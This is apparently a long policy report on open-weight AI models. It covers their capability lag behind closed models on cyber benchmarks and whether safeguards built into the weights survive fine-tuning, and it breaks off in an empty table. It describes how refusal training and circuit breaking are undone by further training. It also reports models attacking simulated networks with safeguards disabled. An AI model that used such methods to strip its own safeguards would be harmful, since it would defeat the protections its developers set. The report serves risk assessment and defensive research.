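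A trillion-parameter model needs a data-center server. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold the weights at 8 bits with about 128 gigabytes to spare. Renting it would cost $16 an hour at $2 per chip, the price assumed earlier for older chips, though newer chips usually cost more. A small company or a determined individual could afford that, at least for short periods. The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 have between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI*, so the largest need two or three such servers at 8 bits.

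Moderate quantization seems to do little harm to a model's performance. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran the 8-bit version on rented servers, because Z.ai appeared to use that version for its customers. As a check, they reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

Hugging Face has used a quantized (compressed) copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on its own systems. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarizes the company's August report, an autonomous agent broke into those systems, and the safeguards on leading closed models blocked them from analyzing the captured attack code. The team then analyzed the code with the quantized model on its own machines.

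People without suitable hardware can pay a commercial host, a company that runs open-weight models and charges for each token. Epoch AI used two such hosts, Together and Fireworks, for some of its tests of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models. Download counts miss this use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, also draws on data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives users access to many hosted models. A host can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them, but they may find the same model at another host, or they can switch to a private copy.

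### How one method can improve every copy

Every unmodified copy of a model has the same weights, so a new technique that works on one copy will work on all the others, including those downloaded before the technique was invented. The inventor does not need to know who has the copies, and the cost of developing the technique does not grow with the number of copies.

A scaffold only exchanges text with the model, so a user with an old copy can install a new scaffold without changing the weights. For example, anyone with a copy of Qwen3.5-27B and the code of the StarHarness scaffold could expect about the same gain in diagnosing computer failures as in the original experiments. Many derivatives of the model would probably benefit too, because they accept the same kinds of text.

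The results of further training can spread in a similar way. A LoRA adapter fits only the base model it was trained for, but everyone who has that model can use it. If 10,000 people used DeepSWE, the roughly $18,000 spent on its reinforcement learning would come to about $1.80 per person. Training data can spread further because developers can also use it to train other base models. A safety fix is just as easy to copy, but people have less reason to install it.

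How much a post-training technique improves a model depends on the model. It may work on every copy of Llama 3.1 without making any of them as good as a current model.

Some of the most valuable methods never become public. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect unpublished advances to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery, and employees who move to other companies.

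### The access and performance effects

The main subject of Pilz and colleagues' paper is what happens as training becomes more efficient. They define "compute efficiency" as the performance a developer can get for a given amount of money spent on training compute. It combines two conversions:

compute = hardware function(investment)

performance = algorithm function(compute)

Cheaper or faster chips improve the first function, and better algorithms improve the second. In 2017, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of at least 200-fold. Pilz and colleagues also cite separate trends for the two causes. The compute needed for this level of accuracy halved about every nine months, and the compute available per dollar doubled about every two years. Over four years, these trends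 multiply to:

2^(48/9) × 2^(48/24) ≈ 40 × 4 = 160

The result is close to the actual fall in cost, and most of it comes from better algorithms.

As efficiency rises, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so those who could already afford the best models can train better ones (the performance effect).

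Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs $400 million today, and that the cost falls tenfold every few years. A large developer has $100 million to spend, a smaller company has $5 million and a research group has $50,000, so none of them can afford it yet. After one tenfold drop, the cost is $40 million and the large developer can afford it. After two, it is $4 million and the smaller company can too. After four, it is $40,000 and so can the research group. Access has widened, but the large developer is still far ahead, because its $100 million now buys training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

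In this basic version of the model, people can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publishing weights changes this. If the large developer in the example publishes the weights of its $40 million AI model, the company and the research group can get it the same day and pay only to run it.

Pilz and colleagues also discuss why the leader's advantage might grow or shrink. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Unpublished algorithms and custom chips extend their lead. But performance on some tasks has a ceiling, which lets everyone else catch up. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing.

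Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to discover most dangerous capabilities first, since these capabilities probably require high performance. They allow for exceptions among specialized models, such as a version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. For general models, this order would leave some time between a capability's first appearance and its wider spread.

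### How far open models trail on general tests

The capability lag is the age of a closed model when an open-weight model first matches it. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

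Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark results. It used a lenient test, treating an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the earlier model in at least 5 percent of these calculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its plausible range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lenient test could count it as level with a later model.

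The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. The index also excludes closed models that companies have not released or that lack enough public results.

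An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by this measure it has grown slightly.

### Cyber tests

AISI measured the lag in cyberattack skills, an area where governments are especially concerned about open weights. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. One used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in software or breaking a code. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those for people with some technical background to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

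AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps that the model must complete in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then got stuck. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

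The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, though extra runs help only where the model sometimes succeeds. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

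AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. The underestimate could be larger for tasks where a tailored scaffold helps a lot, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and they have no active defenders, unlike a real, well-protected network.

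In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American models, which were tested with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. The test covers 41 flaws and gives credit for partial progress.

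| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model reached the most serious level of attack | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and far behind the closed models. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. A single success is weak evidence of the true rate, but if that rate is 10 percent, a user who made ten more attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. They call the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which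 tests they could run.

Later results do not settle whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

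Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rates GLM-5.3 higher. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he argues that it reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as a major advance in cyber capability and had shared only with selected partners. This would mean a lag of less than five months. A lag of six or seven months would instead match GLM-5.3 to models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Lambert says he is not a cyber expert, so the benchmark comparison seems the safer guide. But GLM-5.3 is capable of serious attacks. Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used it to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

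In late 2026, the evaluation company Vals tested AI models in attacks on two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the objectives and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, completed about 81 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED. In the harder network, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Two networks are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result shows that the gap can be modest on some attack tasks, even against a restricted model.

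Another study estimated how long a cyber task can take a human expert before a model's success rate drops to 50 percent. By that measure, GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 4o4-ai reposted. The table lists the estimates given in months.

| Source | Kind of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter test |
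| CAISI | General tests | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| 4o4-ai | Length of cyber tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure the lag in different ways. AISI counts the months from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the days between open-weight releases. If an open-weight model is four months behind when it comes out, and no better one follows for three months, the lag grows to seven months and averages five and a half. A difference of one or two months between estimates may therefore come from the method or from the timing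 of releases.

### Why the lag depends on the task

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap can vary for a single model. The scores are in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Bug repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
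| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Developing attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Scores on the mathematics and science tests are close to the kind of ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. A stronger model can hardly score higher than GLM-5.2 on them, so they are a poor measure of how far GLM-5.2 is behind. The last two tests still leave room for higher scores. ExploitBench scores also depend on the setup, since GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the later joint test.

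PortBench also differs from the tests above it because CAISI wrote it and has not published it. Developers can train on public benchmarks or similar tasks, either deliberately or because the questions are on the internet. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have been in the training data. Measuring the lag only on public tests may therefore underestimate it.

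Long tasks also magnify small differences between models, because errors compound. A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time would finish a five-step task 77 percent of the time, while one that completes each step 98 percent of the time would finish it 90 percent of the time. On a 32-step task, those rates fall to 19 and 52 percent. This could explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's ranges than on its narrow tasks, although AISI cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a particular cyber skill or failed to keep a long plan on track. CAISI found the same pattern with Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and slightly higher on one mathematics test, but it scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 percent on Cybench, a set of cyber challenges for agents.

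Developers' priorities also affect how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 from February 2026. An open-weight model can therefore have a shorter lag in a dangerous field than in general. Kimi K3 may have a longer lag in such fields, possibly because the closed models it allegedly learned from refuse to demonstrate these skills.

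There is less evidence about dangerous fields other than cyber. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

### What an enhancement is worth in months

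The lag is in months, while the estimates of enhancements in the previous section are in multiples of training compute. A rough calculation can put them on the same scale. Suppose that leading developers use 5 times as much training compute every year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute 3 times as effective. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of G is worth:

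months of progress = 12 × log(G) / log(15)

A fivefold gain is worth about 7 months. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and the same gain is worth a little under 6 months. The table also includes larger gains from the typical range in the 2023 survey.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Growth of 15-fold a year | Growth of 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
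| 10 | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 30 | 15.1 months | 12.0 months |

This calculation relies on uncertain inputs. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, which is MIRI's high estimate, and compute grows fivefold, a fivefold gain from an enhancement would be equal to only 3.4 months of progress. Some enhancements may also already be included in the yearly progress in algorithms, so the calculation would count them twice. A gain measured on one benchmark applies only to similar tasks. Still, the results suggest that one good enhancement can be equal to about the entire lag between open and closed models.

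An enhancement to open-weight models would not necessarily close their gap with closed models, because closed developers can also use better scaffolds, more attempts and further training, and often do so first. If a method advances both kinds of model by 7 months, the lag between them stays the same, but both reach any fixed level of capability 7 months earlier.

Let T be the date when the best closed model would reach some dangerous level without the enhancement, L the lag, and g the enhancement's value in months:

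closed model reaches the level at T − g

open-weight model reaches the level at T + L − g

Suppose T is January 2028, the lag is 6 months and the enhancement is worth 7 months. Without the enhancement, the closed model reaches the level in January 2028 and the open-weight model in July 2028. With it, the closed model reaches the level in June 2027 and the open-weight model in December 2027. Defenders still have 6 months between the two dates to prepare, but that period begins and ends 7 months earlier.

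In practice, open-weight and closed models will not benefit equally from post-training enhancements. If closed developers have been using a technique privately and someone publishes it, only open-weight models improve, and their lag behind closed models shrinks. The lag grows if closed developers keep a new technique to themselves. It may also grow if an elaborate scaffold works only with the strongest models, as ProgramBench suggests for long programming tasks.

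An open-weight model can reach a fixed level of capability while closed models stay ahead. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the simulated attack The Last Ones once in July 2026, after four publicly available closed models had already done so. By December, AISI had a harder test, Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The reported results cover only closed models, so they do not yet show how far behind open-weight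 models are on this harder test.

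## Whether limits built into the weights survive modification

Once a model's weights are public, only the limits built into the weights stay with every copy, and users can change those too. Tamper resistance is how well such a limit withstands attempts to remove it. It depends largely on whether the developer trained the model not to output information it had learned, or prevented it from learning that information at all.

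### Refusing and not knowing

A model pre-trained on thousands of papers about viruses retains much of what they contain. If its developer later trains it to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, its answers change, but most of the knowledge remains. People who have the weights can reverse this kind of training quickly and cheaply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

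Refusal training is fragile because it mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who describe fine-tuning's effect as a minimal "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities. A company can even weaken safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents.

Researchers have therefore tried to suppress the knowledge itself. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, trains small LoRA corrections that scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text and leave its processing of other text alone. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning has consistently undone the existing methods of this kind within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

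If filtering removes a subject from the pre-training data, later training has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, and anyone who wants the model to know the subject has to teach it.

| Limit | What it changes | What happens when someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | Nothing in the model | The user can run the model without them |
| Refusal training | How the model responds | Further training reverses it quickly and cheaply |
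| Circuit breaking | How the model processes a subject | Further training reverses it, with somewhat more effort |
| Filtered pre-training data | What the model learns | The user has to teach the subject or supply the information |

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to keep models from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written questions about related but safe topics, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

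Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list, which a Llama model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on these topics. About 92 percent of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of the terms, and the program kept them without further checks. Then a small language model read the rest and estimated whether each document was about the unwanted topics. A report on the flu season and a paper on altering a flu virus might share several of the listed terms, but the filter should remove only the paper. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents. It used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train one of the main models.

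O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, a little over a quarter of the compute for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text. The last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialized material, a stage many developers call mid-training.

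The researchers trained one model on all the documents. For a strongly filtered model, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of the documents in the last stage. For a weakly filtered model, they used the classifier in the last stage and removed only 5 percent of the documents there, so almost half of the documents flagged by the word list were kept. They trained the filtered models on some text twice so that every model processed the same number of tokens.

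When a subject is rare, most of the text that even an accurate filter removes is harmless. Suppose 1 in 1,000 documents is about the unwanted subject, and a filter catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 documents, it removes 95 of the 100 unwanted ones, along with 999 harmless ones. A stricter filter would miss fewer than 5 unwanted documents but remove even more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

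### What the filtered models knew

Testing whether a model lacks knowledge is hard. WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should get 25 percent right, but always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a version that presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

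On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the filtered topics. The filtered models might therefore lack knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs but these tests do not cover.

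### Resistance to further training

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the removed topics by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

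This was not much training in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amount to 0.06 percent of each model's original training data, and a run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. Anyone who can manage 10,000 steps can probably manage more. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. Their text came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and assembling truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They do not know how much of that material someone would need.

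Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make this sufficiently burdensome. Even then, the safeguards may protect the public only for a while, because one group that removes them can publish the retrained model for everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data, hoping this would make models even harder to retrain than filtering alone did. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific documents in two ways, one with errors that a layperson would not notice and one that repeatedly digressed into school-level cell biology. Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounds like biology still helps a model guess correctly.

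### Information from outside the model

A model without stored knowledge of a subject can still read about it. Many agent scaffolds include a search tool that adds its results to the model's input.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. They instructed it to write questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question and the possible answers. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts but had not affected the models' ability to find a fact in a passage.

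Circuit breaking also disrupts how a model processes what it reads, so filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when given an abstract that contained the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, none of the defenses worked.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so when an agent can read and combine hundreds of documents, which would take a person weeks.

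The experiment could also overstate the problem, because the researchers gave the model the right passage, while an agent has to find it. A model with no background in a field may search for the wrong things or fail to notice that two sources contradict each other. A good scaffold can help with the search, as it did when Qwen3-8B had to identify a film producer, but that question took only two searches. How well a filtered model could carry out a long scientific project with a search tool is still unknown.

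For hosted models, this weakness can be an advantage. A company could filter a model's training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive research only for customers it trusts. The developer of a downloaded model cannot control what users connect it to.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

Filtering appears to work better for scientific facts than for general tendencies. In two other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. One explanation is that a model needs to see toxic text to recognize and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies only to tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as being offensive or going along with harmful requests. Scientific facts are precise and usually appear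 in only a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources.

Results for scientific knowledge are also mixed. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to create durable limits, but removing narrower scientific topics does not. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

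Hacking is a harder case because much of it is ordinary programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, and run tests. A developer cannot remove these abilities without making the model bad at programming. Text about security flaws is also useful for fixing them, so there are far more borderline documents to filter than in a specialized branch of virology. And an agent can learn much of what it needs from a program's source code if it has access to it, much as the filtered biology models could use an abstract.

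Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are so closely connected with useful ones.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to build a limit into the weights of a commercial model. The British and American governments tested its earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed training material related to hacking before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

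K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Moonshot's launch post, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks, as The News also describes in *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

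Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a version trained without these cuts. In its own unpublished test, an agent gets a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. The table combines scores from Constantin and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
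|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

All five scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks. In that case, the released model solved 17 and the version without the cuts solved 19. Two equally capable models could differ by two tasks by chance. Even if the difference is real, it is small next to the released model's ten-task gain over Kimi K3, which solved 7. The released model made that gain without the removed material, which supports the view that general training can produce most of this skill. Alternatively, Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of relevant data.

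The published ExploitBench results also suggest that K3.1 Pro is highly capable. IT之家 lists its score as 74.7 percent, compared with between 83 and 100 percent for three leading closed models. Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 percent in the government test in July, though the setups may have differed.

Moonshot does not claim that the model is harmless. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company said when it introduced the model that it does not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, it met this goal if only open-weight models are counted, since the released model scored just below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and the version without the cuts scored just above it. According to Maier, Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This kind of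 standard weakens over time, because Moonshot can release a stronger model each time a competitor does. Moonshot argues that releasing such a model is worthwhile because open weights help more organizations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on November 4, the last day of the period it had announced, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The license allows users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Outsiders can now check the score of 81 percent on similar tests, and test how easily further training would restore what Moonshot removed. No such recovery test seems to be public yet.

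K3.1 Pro may resist modification less than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data from the first token. Moonshot's omissions are described only for mid-training and reinforcement learning, and K3.1 Pro started from a model that had already finished pre-training. Whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in that stage is probably still in the weights, and outsiders can add the omitted material through further training. For most of them, the greater obstacle is the model's size, which is the same as Kimi K3's. An attacker may also see little reason to retrain K3.1 Pro when a rival open-weight model already does as well on Moonshot's test.

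### What remains untested

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, grouped into five areas: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing models under tampering, releasing models in stages, and tracing models after release. Several of the problems in choosing training data bear directly on whether the results from *Deep Ignorance* would hold for a leading model.

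One uncertainty is whether the results hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and the models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. They had no training as chatbots or agents and could process only text. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so the few that a filter misses could matter more, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. Filters also have to work in many languages, and on images as well as text. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter failed, and then have to start again.

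A model may still infer what the filter removed. Language models can sometimes combine scattered pieces of information from their training data into a conclusion that no single document contains, so a dangerous ability could emerge from documents that each look harmless. Removing one subject might also weaken a model in another that nobody thought to test.

The UK AI Security Institute has rated the available safeguards on effectiveness, robustness and need for further research, using its technical staff's best guesses. It considers training data curation one of the two most important techniques because it can reduce the risk of a release, though the institute's researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance* and so have a stake in the method. It is less hopeful about current tamper-resistant fine-tuning, which others can easily undo. Filters supplied with the weights are trivial to switch off,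 but the institute still sees some value in them against accidents and unskilled misuse.

Its other top-ranked technique is an audit with full access to the model. Testers who can only send requests and read the replies cannot find out what the model would do after someone changes its weights.

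## Testing before release what others could build

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release. This makes sense for a hosted model, because customers will use that form and the developer keeps control of it. For an open-weight model, such a test covers only use of the unchanged model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of earlier releases, whose developers mainly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests.

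In one test of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had the model write long answers to questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training to remove the refusals and improve its performance in biology, the model scored above the baseline for human experts. The first score measured only OpenAI's refusal training, which other people can undo.

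### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a model can give. In its guidelines for such tests, METR (2024) recommends aiming for a score that reflects what people could plausibly get from the model with post-training enhancements, because someone may fine-tune or prompt it differently later. The elicitation gap is the amount by which testers fall short:

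elicitation gap = best score later users can get − score the testers got

Testers know only their own score at release, so they cannot calculate the gap between it and what others could achieve with the model. Researchers can find a minimum value for this gap later by working harder to raise the score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high elicitation. A tester who stopped at the lower figure would have underestimated the model by at least 29 percentage points. The gap on this benchmark is probably smaller for newer models, since Liu and Han found that an elaborate commercial scaffold hardly beat a simple one.

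Even careful testers treat their results as minimums. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its research on time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models can complete, and still describes the horizons as lower bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a test configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the result. (What developers should disclose about their tests is a separate question.)

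### How hard testers try

Testers must choose the tools, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the amount of further training. Any of these choices can cause them to miss an ability. For example, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in only one of ten attempts. If UK AISI and CAISI had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing the success.

The table compares the settings of several cyber tests. The entries for o1, o3 and Claude come from a comparison in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

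| Model and tester | Attempts counted per task | Further training by the testers |
|---|---|---|
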